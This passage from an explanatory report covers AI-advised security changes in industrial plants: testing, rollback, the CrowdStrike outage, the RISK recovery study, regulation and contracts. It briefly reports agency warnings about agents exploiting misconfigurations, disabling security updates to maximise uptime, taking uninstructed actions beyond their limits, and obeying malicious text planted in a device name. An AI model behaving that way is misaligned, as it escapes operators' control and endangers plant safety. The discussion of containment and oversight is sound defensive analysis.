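At night, the level drops by only 5 centimetres a minute. It falls to 3.5 metres, the margin is about 0.83, and the same update passes. The utility can therefore replace a vague instruction to patch at a quiet time with a specific one to patch at night. It should also simulate a failed update. If the controller doesn't restart, the tank reaches its limit after 30 minutes by day and 60 minutes at night, and staff would need to get the pump running before then.

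The simulation can't show the update's benefit. A patch makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't improve the tank level over the next 30 minutes. The digital twin in OperAItor searches for actions that improve the process, so it would rank most security changes no higher than doing nothing. T4 only checks whether an action does too much harm, so it is more suitable for checking security changes. A person or another program still has to judge the security benefit.

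Gates T0 to T3 carry over more easily because they don't need a model of the process, but someone has to write requirements for each kind of change. For example, before a firewall restricts access to a controller, T1 could require the results of a recent failover test. T2 could require the record to cover what happens if operators lose contact with the controller, and T3 could require a control engineer to confirm the list of machines that need access.

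Strict gates should cause less harm when applied to preventive changes, which can usually wait, than they did in OperAItor, where a fault was already under way. An attack is closer to the OperAItor case, because the intruder can continue if the validator rejects every proposal.

OperAItor's agents couldn't interfere with the plant's safety functions, so the plant still shut down when an agent made a bad decision. Security changes, however, can affect those functions. In a plant where control and safety systems share a network, a firewall rule could block messages that a safety function depends on. A simulation that assumes the function still works would overstate how safe the change is. The gates should therefore require separate evidence and approval for any change that could affect the safety system.

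A 30-minute simulation of the pump controller's firewall rule would show no effect on the tank, because the primary server wouldn't fail during the simulation. An LLM judge might check whether a standby server exists, but it could equally accept the 30-day recording as enough evidence. A gate that required a failover test would have blocked the rule until the utility ran one, even if the gate's author didn't know about the standby server.

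## Testing, staged rollout and recovery after a bad change

An approved change can still be wrong, so a careful plant first tries it where a failure would do little harm and keeps a way to undo it. If the hypothetical water utility tests a failover right after installing the firewall rule for its pump controller, it finds the flaw within minutes instead of at the first real failover.

### From backup to normal operation

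Staff first need to back up whatever the change will alter, such as a firewall's configuration or a PLC's program. They also need to test the backup by restoring it on spare equipment, because the file can be incomplete or need software that the plant no longer has. It may also lack set points that operators have changed since the backup.

The next step is to use a test bench, a copy of part of the plant that is separate from the live process. CISA advises owners to consider one before they put AI systems into production, and they can use the same bench to test changes that an AI recommends. A virtual PLC, software that runs the same control program as the real device, can repeat a test hundreds of times at little cost. A real PLC of the same model also exposes faults in its hardware and firmware. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, 2026), a study of recovery from attacks, used virtual PLCs to screen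 scenarios quickly and then repeated the tests on real ones, where the timing is more realistic.

A bench test of the patch that led to NASA's oven fire would probably have shown that the reboot stopped the temperature software, if the bench ran that software. For the Hatch nuclear plant, a bench test with only the office computer would have shown a normal reboot.

Staff then make the live change during a maintenance window, when the process can tolerate a failure and the right people are on site. The window has to include time to undo the change. If it closes at 4:00 and restoring the old firmware takes 40 minutes, staff have to decide by 3:20 whether to keep the new version.

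Changing a few devices before the rest limits the damage from a fault, but a small first group can miss a rare one. Suppose a firmware update crashes one PLC in 20. Updating a single PLC first has a 5 percent chance of exposing the fault, and updating ten has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10). A software company with millions of customers can find much rarer faults this way than a utility with 40 controllers. A plant with a primary and a standby server can update the standby first, switch over to it, and leave the primary untouched until the standby has run properly for a while.

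A functional test checks whether the plant can still do its work. Ricci (2026), in *Validation is Maintenance*, writes that deploying a patch does not necessarily validate it, and that security, engineering and operations teams need to agree on when a change is complete. For the pump rule, the security team might consider the job complete once the firewall blocks the other addresses. The operators should also require a test that they can read the tank level and start the pump with the primary server switched off. That test carries little risk, because the PLC keeps controlling the pump with its own logic while the screens are blank.

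Finally, staff watch the changed equipment for a set period. They could instead keep watching until every event on a list has occurred, such as a failover, a pump changeover and the month-end report.

| Step | An error it can expose | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the backup on spare equipment | An incomplete backup | Set points changed since the backup |
| Virtual PLC | A mistake in control logic | A firmware fault in one hardware version |
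| Real PLC on a bench | A crash after a patch | Dependence on a computer outside the bench |
| One live device first | A fault that soon affects every device | A fault that affects one device in 20 |
| Functional test with failover | The blocked standby server | A combination of events that nobody tests |
| Observation period | A weekly task that fails | An event that happens once a year |

If a step exposes an error, staff roll the change back. This is quick for a firewall rule, and some network devices do it automatically unless an engineer confirms the change within a few minutes. The automatic rollback helps when the change has locked the engineer out. Firmware is harder to roll back because some devices can't install an older version. Restoring a PLC's old program can be dangerous if the state of the process has since changed, for instance if the program starts a pump that feeds a tank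 that is now full.

Rollback also gets harder with time. If the utility discovers the flaw in the pump rule after a year, its firewall may have had 30 other changes since. Restoring last year's configuration would undo those too, so the change record has to show which lines belong to each change. But removing the rule would let every address send commands to the pump again. Adding the standby server to the rule is better, though this is a new change and needs its own test.

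### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, its attack-detection software. More than 8 million Windows systems entered reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No AI advice was involved. CrowdStrike's engineers had written new rules for recognising an attack technique, and the company regards such rules as configuration data, not code.

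CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault arose:

1. In February 2024 the company added a new type of detection rule to the Falcon sensor, the program that runs on each customer's computer. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch, because every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing input.
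3. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a specific value in the 21st field. An automated validator checked the rule against the definition, which promised 21 inputs, and passed it.
4. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The validator had compared the rule with an incorrect description of the sensor, so checking more rules against it would have produced the same result. Running the new rule once on an ordinary computer would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the sensor the relevant kind of notification.

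Earlier successes had made that test seem unnecessary. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company had released one rule of this type in March and three in April, and all had worked. It released the July rules partly because of those successes and partly because it trusted the validator. But none of the earlier rules had used the 21st field, so their success did not show what would happen when one did. The 30-day recording at the water utility has the same weakness because it contains no failover.

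The update reached so many machines because CrowdStrike did not release this kind of content in stages. Microsoft's certification tests covered new versions of the sensor and the detection rules current at the time, but not rules released later.

CrowdStrike then changed its build tools to check that the number of inputs matches, and its sensor to check the length of the list before reading from it. The company now tests every new rule in the program that will interpret it. A rule goes first to a small group of test machines (a canary group), then to successively larger groups called rings. After each step, CrowdStrike collects data for a period it calls bake-in time and rolls the rule back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

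Staged release would have limited the damage in July more than the other changes, because the first group would have crashed almost immediately. It would help much less with the pump rule, because the utility could install similar rules at one pumping station after another, watch each for a month, and see no fault until a primary server failed.

Customer control over updates matters in a plant because a supplier's automatic updates can bypass the plant's change management. Control servers and operator screens often run Windows. An owner could send new detection rules to office computers first and to the control servers a few days later, but the control servers would lack the newest rules in the meantime. Recovery can also be slow, since a computer that keeps rebooting may not run long enough to receive a correction. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online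 again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

### Noticing a fault after the change

After a change, software can compare each device with its baseline configuration. This catches a change that someone made without approval or applied to the wrong device. It doesn't catch an approved mistake, because staff add the approved change to the baseline. At the utility, the flawed firewall rule would match the baseline, so the comparison wouldn't flag it.

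Alarms can reveal the effects of a bad change. Process alarms respond to the equipment, for instance when the tank level falls too low or a reading stops updating, while network alarms respond to traffic. If the firewall logs the messages it drops, the standby server's first failed attempt to poll the PLC appears in the log within seconds of the failover. Operators can find the cause much faster from that entry than by inspecting the standby server, but only if the entry reaches the control room. In many organisations it would go to a security team, who might mistake the standby server for an intruder because they see an unknown machine sending Modbus commands.

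Plants often notice trouble late. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that respondents to a SANS survey published on 10 November 2026 had detected 41 percent of their cyber incidents within 24 hours. SANS says this share was above half in each of the two previous years, but *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025) put the 2025 figure at "nearly half", so the decline may be small. In the 2026 survey, dedicated OT monitoring found 38 percent of the incidents, and human operators noticed 20 percent. These figures cover attacks, and a bad change may be harder to notice because monitoring tools look mainly for intruders.

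### Tracing a change to the AI

When staff suspect that a change caused a problem, they need to know where it came from. CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce, even though regulators may require one. The simplest measure is to give the AI system its own account that no person uses. If an agent logs in to a firewall with an engineer's account, its changes are logged under the engineer's name. A separate account also lets staff cut off the AI without locking anyone else out.

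A separate login isn't enough when the AI only advises, because the engineer who applies the change will appear in the log. The change record therefore has to link to the AI's proposal and keep:

- the model and its version
- the data it used, such as the dates of a traffic recording
- the original proposal and any edits
- the person who approved it
- the exact commands sent to the device, and its settings before and after

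These details let staff find similar errors. If the utility learns that the 30-day recording missed a standby server, it can search for every other rule based on that recording and test those rules before another primary server fails. Without a record of which rules came from the recording, it would have to review the whole firewall. CISA also wants AI vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice. A plant could then use the version number to identify the changes that version recommended.

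CISA recommends failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Switching off the AI may be enough when it is an agent that continuously adjusts a process, but it isn't enough for an advisory system, because the firewall rules adopted on its advice stay in place.

### Whether there is still time to recover

Detecting a fault helps only if the plant can still correct it. Abbas and colleagues call a plant's condition "too late to recover" if, by the time an alarm sounds, its own recovery procedure can no longer work or would cause a second danger. RISK, which they published in September 2026, searches for such conditions in four steps:

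1. Software extracts rules from the PLC programs, alarm settings and recovery procedures, such as "raise an alarm when the tank level reaches 90".
2. It analyses records of normal operation to determine how close the process comes to its limits, how fast it approaches them and how quickly recovery actions restore the margin.
3. An LLM, GPT-4, proposes sequences of manipulations by an attacker, and software rejects any that go outside the permitted ranges.
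4. A virtual PLC runs the rest. When the attack is detected, the manipulation stops, the recovery procedure starts, and the software records whether it succeeds.

One scenario uses a water tank that overflows at a level of 100. An attacker gradually reduces the outflow and increases the inflow. The alarm threshold is 90, but the system checks at intervals, so the level has reached 96 when recovery begins. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and the level rises about 1.5 units per second in the meantime. Recovery works only if

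distance to the limit > rate of rise × time the action needs.

Here the distance is 4 and the right-hand side is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, so the tank overflows even though the operator does the right thing.

A bad recommendation could use up the same margin without an attacker. Suppose an ordinary fault makes the level rise 1.5 units per second, and the valve starts to close 2 seconds after the alarm. With the alarm at 90, the valve starts to close at 93 and the level peaks at 97.5. If an AI advises raising the alarm threshold to 93 to avoid nuisance alarms, the valve starts to close at 96 and the level would reach 100.5. The new setting would cause no trouble in normal operation, and an observation period would show only fewer alarms.

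Abbas and colleagues tested RISK on a miniature factory and on two systems that combine real PLCs with simulated processes. They then repeated the scenarios with stronger protection, including earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment may change, and extra recovery actions.

| System | Scenarios | Too late to recover | Too late with stronger protection | Median time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
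| Factory | 188 | 137 | 38 | 5 seconds |
| Chemical plant | 171 | 132 | 39 | 18 seconds |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 | 34 | 7 seconds |
| Total | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) | |

In 222 of the 392 failures, the procedure couldn't restore the process in time. In the other 170, it created another hazard. In the chemical plant, for example, operators cool an overheating reactor and vent its gas to a scrubber to be neutralised. If the attacker has already pushed the process too far, the extra gas can overload the scrubber and escape untreated.

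RISK deliberately looks for failures, so the 76 percent is not an estimate of how often recovery fails. Two other attack generators that don't look for failures produced unrecoverable conditions in only 7 and 8 percent of their scenarios. The comparison with stronger protection is more useful because it shows that ordinary engineering measures removed 72 percent of the failures RISK had found. Better detection alone helped less. Two published attack detectors acted in time in 28 and 20 percent of the 392 cases.

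Software carried out the recovery actions in these tests. Human operators could take longer to start, though they might also improvise, which RISK doesn't model. When the team used only 60 percent of the operating records, chosen at random, RISK still found unrecoverable conditions in 72 to 75 percent of scenarios. This suggests that RISK can tolerate random gaps in the records, but it doesn't show how well RISK works when the records contain no example of a rare event.

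RISK would probably miss the flaw in the pump example because it assumes that recovery commands reach the equipment. The flawed rule would prevent operators on the standby server from sending any.

### Emergency shutdown

Abbas and colleagues also applied RISK offline to the steam boiler of a commercial fertilizer plant, using 12 days of operating records. In the scenario they found, an attacker slowly raises the burner's firing rate from 60 to 80 percent, so the water level in the boiler's drum falls, and then starts closing the feedwater valve. The alarm works and the recovery procedure starts at once, but the level keeps falling until the protection system shuts the boiler down.

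The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and revised their recovery guidance to call for earlier intervention, a check that valves respond, and regular inspection and calibration of the equipment needed for recovery.

The shutdown protected the boiler but interrupted production, so RISK counts the case as a failed recovery. The three test systems had no separate safety system. In a real plant with a safety instrumented system, some of the 392 failures would have ended in a shutdown instead of an overflow or a collision.

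A safety instrumented system can only move the process to a state that its designers considered safe. At a water utility, stopping a pump protects the pump but may leave a town without water. Staff also can't tell from a shutdown alone what caused it, and if they restart the plant without finding the bad setting, the same fault can happen again.

### Running the plant by hand

The last resort is for people to open valves and start pumps on site. SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical operations could run this way for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable, 34 percent said partially capable, and 40 percent did not know. The remaining 11 percent presumably could not. Seven vendors, including Dragos and Claroty, sponsored the survey, and some of them sell monitoring for industrial networks.

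Water utilities may be better prepared. According to an undated SANS Institute page, 61 percent of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually. The page gives no minimum duration, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Security leaders are more confident than practitioners. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that every security leader who answered a separate SANS survey expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the office network, and 62 percent expected to rely on manual control for a time. The question differed from the one put to practitioners, and SANS doesn't say how many leaders replied. Only 14 percent of the leaders reported routine technical testing. Plant managers and frontline staff have to attend incident exercises in 58 percent of programmes, compared with 83 percent for office IT security,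 although frontline staff would have to operate the plant manually.

Estimates of recovery time are also uncertain. Hinton reports that 27 percent of respondents expect to restore their most critical facility within a day. The share rises to 46 percent among organisations whose plans include control systems and are tested at least yearly. Better-prepared plants probably do recover faster, but these figures are forecasts. Hinton cites research by the data-security company Cohesity that found real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

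Manual operation depends on a few people. In the same survey, 68 percent said that losing one or two key individuals would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that a third are deploying AI or automation to cope with staff shortages. That may relieve the remaining staff, but CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA recommends that they practise checking an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

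SANS advises plants to test at least once a year with the operators who would run the process by hand. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) reports that CISA and allied agencies also want owners to build isolation points into their networks, so that essential services can continue while the rest is cut off. Plants need to practise using these isolation points too.

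The invented utility could do both tests in one morning. It would first switch off the primary server to test the failover, which would expose the firewall rule. It would then disconnect the standby too and have an operator run the pump from the panel beside it. This would show how long someone takes to reach the site and whether they know how to read the tank level without a screen.

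## What regulators, standards and contracts require

Most government guidance on AI in industrial networks is voluntary, and the European Union's AI law does not cover most systems that only give security advice. Older rules on plant changes, such as IEC 62443, the US grid standards and the process-safety rule, still apply when an AI proposes the change, but they set no standard for the quality of its advice. A utility that wants evidence of that quality usually has to ask for it in the contract.

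### Guidance on AI in plants

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies advise owners to consider whether an established tool would meet their needs before turning to AI. If the AI only gives advice, the agencies want its recommendations to go through the plant's existing change management. They urge more caution when an AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

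Their firmest warning is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible facts.

The warning still allows an LLM to propose a change for a person to decide on. But in the phishing experiment, nearly half the analysts missed a threat after an AI had labelled it harmless, so a person's approval may not add much protection. It can also be hard to recognise a safety decision. The pump rule looks like a security measure, and only someone who knows about the standby server would see that it could cause operators to lose control of the pump.

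The agencies want owners to test an AI system in stages, starting with simple simulations that can be repeated quickly, moving to realistic copies of the plant with real controllers, and then continuing in production.

Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, but the agencies leave the numbers to each plant. The invented utility might stop using its advisory system after any month in which engineers find serious flaws in three or more of 20 proposals. If 5 percent of proposals are seriously flawed, this would happen by chance in about 8 percent of months, or roughly once a year. If the rate doubled to 10 percent, the utility would reach the threshold in only about a third of months. The count leaves out flaws that nobody finds, so the utility should also stop using the system after any failed failover test.

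The agencies ask AI vendors to disclose signs of improper advice. This goes beyond ordinary vulnerability reporting, because a product can give bad advice without having a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

The agencies write that all actions taken under the guidance are voluntary, and they acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. Cisco, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell AI tools for plants, contributed to the guidance, although some of its recommendations would cost vendors money.

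### Guidance on agents

Six agencies from five countries followed with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April and CISA (2026) a day later. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, was the lead author. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

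The agencies give system resets as an example of an action that calls for a human check. The experimental agent that defends water-tank controllers by resetting computers would therefore have to wait for a person, and would lose much of its speed. Ghanem's catalogue of pre-approved actions fits the guidance better, if those actions really are low-risk.

The agencies also warn that an agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. In a plant, it would be just as worrying if an agent told to remove every known weakness restarted a controller while the pump it runs was needed.

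Little evidence supports some of the recommended safeguards. The agencies suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy and that several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes. In the simulated chemical plant, a second call to the same LLM was the least helpful validator. Several agents that read the same incomplete inventory would probably agree on the pump rule.

ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote this guidance for IT environments and refer readers with industrial networks to the December 2025 document. A plant that uses agents needs both documents, because this guidance covers permissions in much more detail but barely deals with the physical process.

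### Incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting and reporting incidents in which highly capable AI agents do things they were not told to do. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for such AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate these agents, though the practices "may also apply to deployers". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments where developers test models.

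A few of the recommended practices apply to a plant. Owners should assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and should build a quick way to stop an agent. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen the agent's containment before letting it resume. The agencies would restrict tests in which one AI attacks another's controls to places where a stray action could not harm critical systems, which for a water utility means a test bench.

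The reporting terms fit AI recommendations less well. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits set by its operator, such as moving physical equipment without authorisation. The pump rule would not count as an incident or a near-miss, because the system did what the utility asked and a person approved the result. An agent that obeys malicious text planted in a device name would not count as the source of one either, because the agencies count an attacker's text as instructions. A plant that adopts these terms needs an extra category for harmful advice from a system that stayed within its limits.

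US policy may also move towards wider use of AI in plants. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a 17 November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. One of its three areas is enabling AI-based defences in industrial networks.

### The EU AI Act and security advisers

The EU AI Act is binding, including on suppliers outside the EU that sell there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, test and document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing such a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

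McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains when an AI system in critical infrastructure belongs to this class. It has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its maker intends it as a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- It is for use in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
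- The organisation using it is a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate EU directive.

The same system can therefore be high-risk at a large designated utility but not at a small one. Ordinary factories are not on the list.

Recital 55, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's draft does the same and gives cybersecurity monitoring of energy networks as an example. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on how much damage its advice can do. An advisory system that proposes only firewall rules and patches is therefore very probably not high-risk, even though one of its rules could leave operators unable to control a pump.

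The exclusion covers only AI intended "solely" for cybersecurity. The draft treats an AI as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load, stability or shutdown procedures. Several industrial monitoring products look for both intruders and failing equipment, so they could be classified either way. Under the Act, a vendor's sales material counts as evidence of a product's intended purpose, so a vendor that advertises protection against physical accidents weakens its claim to the exclusion. Advice to raise a tank's alarm threshold would also be hard to describe as purely cybersecurity.

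An AI adviser might also count as high-risk by a more general route. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even when it has no safety purpose. Read broadly, this would cover an adviser that can disable a pump. But an amendment in July 2026 ties the term to components intended to prevent or mitigate risks, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) predate that amendment and are not binding in any case. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. The specific exclusion for cybersecurity seems more likely to prevail than the general route, but a large utility should get legal advice before relying on the exclusion.

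Recital 55 also concerns only infrastructure. AI built into a regulated product can be high-risk under separate provisions. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that a Commission document treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. A wireless gateway with built-in AI could therefore face requirements that the same software on a server would not.

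The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the main dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure |
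| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using before December 2027 |

McCann FitzGerald adds that other high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private water utility could therefore keep an older system indefinitely, but a city-run one may be excluded from this exemption as a public authority. It is unclear whether replacing the LLM inside an advisory system would count as a significant design change.

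### The Cyber Resilience Act

An advisory system that is not classed as high-risk must still meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if its maker sells it in the EU. The Act covers software and hardware products together with their remote data processing (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024), so an LLM that runs in the cloud may still be covered. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027 and include designing products securely and providing security updates throughout a stated support period.

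The law should improve some of the data that advisory systems depend on, because it will require suppliers of controllers and firewalls to handle vulnerabilities more systematically. It does much less about wrong advice. If an attacker can alter the advisory system's output, the maker has a vulnerability to fix, but there is probably nothing to report when the system proposes the pump rule because its recording contained no failover.

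### Standards in progress

A company can show that it meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements by following harmonised European standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) counts only one such standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The high-risk requirements were postponed partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

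In the United States, NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI. NIST has also worked on a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Such profiles help an organisation choose and prioritise safeguards, but following one is voluntary and doesn't certify a product.

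ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is the international work closest to plant safety. It discusses AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An advisory system is closest to the last case. A technical report sets no requirements, so a vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, but the committee was still drafting it in 2025. If a vendor cites either document, a buyer should ask which edition and part the vendor means, and what the vendor tested.

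### An assurance case for the pump adviser

Without a suitable standard, an owner can organise the evidence itself in an assurance case. This is a structured document with a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Safety engineers have long used them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. A short one for the invented utility might read:

- Claim: the advisory system will cause the utility to leave a harmful firewall rule in place less than once in 20 years.
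- Argument: every proposed rule has to pass a software comparison with a list of required connections, and then a failover test.
- Evidence: the signed list, the software's results on rules with planted errors, and the records of past failover tests.

The argument needs numbers, and the following ones are invented. Suppose the system proposes 40 rules a year and 5 percent of them, or two, would block a connection the plant needs. The comparison catches 80 percent of these, and the failover test catches 95 percent of the rest. The expected number that remain is

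2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year,

or one in 50 years, which supports the claim.

A sceptical reader should then look for a reason why both checks might fail together. Perhaps the staff wrote both the list and the test plan from the same old network drawings. If half the flawed rules that pass the comparison involve equipment missing from those drawings, the failover test can't find them either. The number becomes

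2 × 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.21 a year,

or about one in five years, and the claim fails. The utility could repair the argument by changing the test. Staff would switch off each primary server in turn and try to operate every pump, whether or not the drawings show a standby. This would find the flaw in the pump rule.

The example also shows how an assurance case can mislead. A manager could easily have signed the first version, with its tidy evidence and correct arithmetic. Someone other than the case's author or the system's vendor should look for weaknesses. Results from a benchmark such as ADMITBench can support one part of the argument, but only for plants and faults like those in the benchmark.

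### What a buyer can demand

The December 2025 guidance recommends several contract terms, including ones that require the vendor to describe a product's AI features explicitly and let the owner decide when to disable them. It also advises owners to ask where the vendor hosts its models and whether the product can work on site without a constant cloud connection. McCann FitzGerald points out that a designated utility can use its procurement documents to require compliance with the AI Act's high-risk requirements without revealing its designation. A utility could write the same requirements, such as logging and human oversight, into a contract for a system that the Act leaves out.

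| Demand | What the contract could say | What it won't show |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on the buyer's own network | A trial in which engineers check every proposal and failover tests follow | Flaws that neither the engineers nor the tests reveal |
| Records of rejected advice | The buyer can export each proposal, the decision and the reason | Whether reviewers examined the advice they accepted |
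| Notice of model changes | 30 days' warning, test results on saved cases, and a right to keep the old version for a time | Errors unlike those in the saved cases |
| A way to switch the AI off | The buyer controls the switch, and monitoring and alarms keep working without the AI | Which existing settings came from the AI |

Measuring an error rate takes longer than a short sales trial allows. If a system makes n proposals and none is harmful, the buyer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of harmful proposals is below about 3/n. A trial of 100 proposals with no harmful ones therefore supports an upper limit of 3 percent. Supporting a limit of 1 percent takes 300 such proposals, or 30 weeks at ten a week. A vendor that replaces its model every three months would make the buyer restart the count each time, so buyers have reason to negotiate the notice period for model changes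 together with the error rate.

A vendor can also report high accuracy for a system whose warnings are mostly false. The agencies advise owners to compare false positives with how common real problems are. Suppose 20 of a plant's 1,000 device settings are dangerous. A system finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 safe ones, or 49. It classifies about 95 percent of the settings correctly, but only 18 of its 67 warnings (27 percent) are correct. An engineer who acts on every warning makes 49 needless changes, some of which could interrupt the process.

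If engineers keep rejecting proposals for the same reason, such as a missing standby server, the utility can search the rules it has already accepted for the same mistake. A very low rejection rate could mean good advice or inattentive reviewers, and planting errors in the proposals helps to show which.

The notice of changes should cover the LLM, the instructions the vendor gives it, the document search and the criteria for matching devices to vulnerabilities. The utility could keep 50 past proposals with known answers, including some that its engineers rejected, and rerun them whenever the vendor changes one of these components. If the vendor rents its model from another company, the old version may not be available for long, so the contract should specify what happens when that company withdraws it.

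Contract terms on data are harder to decide. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams are very valuable to attackers, and advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted AI. But the advisory system proposed the pump rule partly because nobody had given it the drawings or the failover procedure. Running a model on site would reduce the exposure, although a smaller model may make more mistakes. The utility could instead withhold the drawings from the AI and have a control engineer check each proposal against them. This is safer for the data, but the check then depends entirely on that engineer.

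Small utilities may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms, but several could buy together or ask a trade association for standard ones. If a vendor refuses everything else, the off switch is probably the demand to keep, because it costs the vendor little to provide and lets the utility stop relying on a system it no longer trusts.

### Liability when approved advice fails

If the pump rule fails, customers and the regulator will normally hold the utility responsible first, because it runs the plant and one of its employees approved the change. The agencies likewise write that humans are ultimately responsible for safety. In the EU, directors can also face personal liability, because the NIS2 directive on network security requires management to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures.

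Whether the utility can recover its losses from the vendor depends largely on the contract and on who caused the error. Software contracts commonly cap damages and exclude lost revenue, and a vendor can argue that it sold advice the customer was free to reject. That argument is strong if the utility withheld its failover procedure or skipped a required test, but much weaker if the vendor knew that short recordings miss standby servers and did not disclose it. A contractual duty to disclose improper advice would make the utility's claim easier to prove in the second case.

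A buyer can also negotiate in advance who pays for errors. The vendor could pay for errors it knew about or that came from an unannounced model change, and the utility could pay for those that came from missing site data or untested changes. An integrator that placed the traffic sensor badly might share the cost. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. A policy binds only the organisation that writes it, so the vendor's share has to be in the contract.

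People injured by a failure may have a separate claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Companies can't claim for their own losses under the directive, so the utility couldn't use it to recover the cost of a stopped pump.

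How courts will treat bad advice under these rules is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An advisory system is like the newspaper in that a person chooses whether to follow its advice, but the advice comes from software, which now counts as a product. The case for liability should be stronger when the software applies the change itself.

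A person's approval shouldn't automatically decide who is at fault. An engineer who saw only a correct-looking rule and a complete form had little chance of finding the missing server, and blaming the engineer would not improve the next approval. To decide fairly, a court or an insurer would need the full change record, including the AI's original proposal. The contract should therefore let the utility keep that record after it stops using the product.
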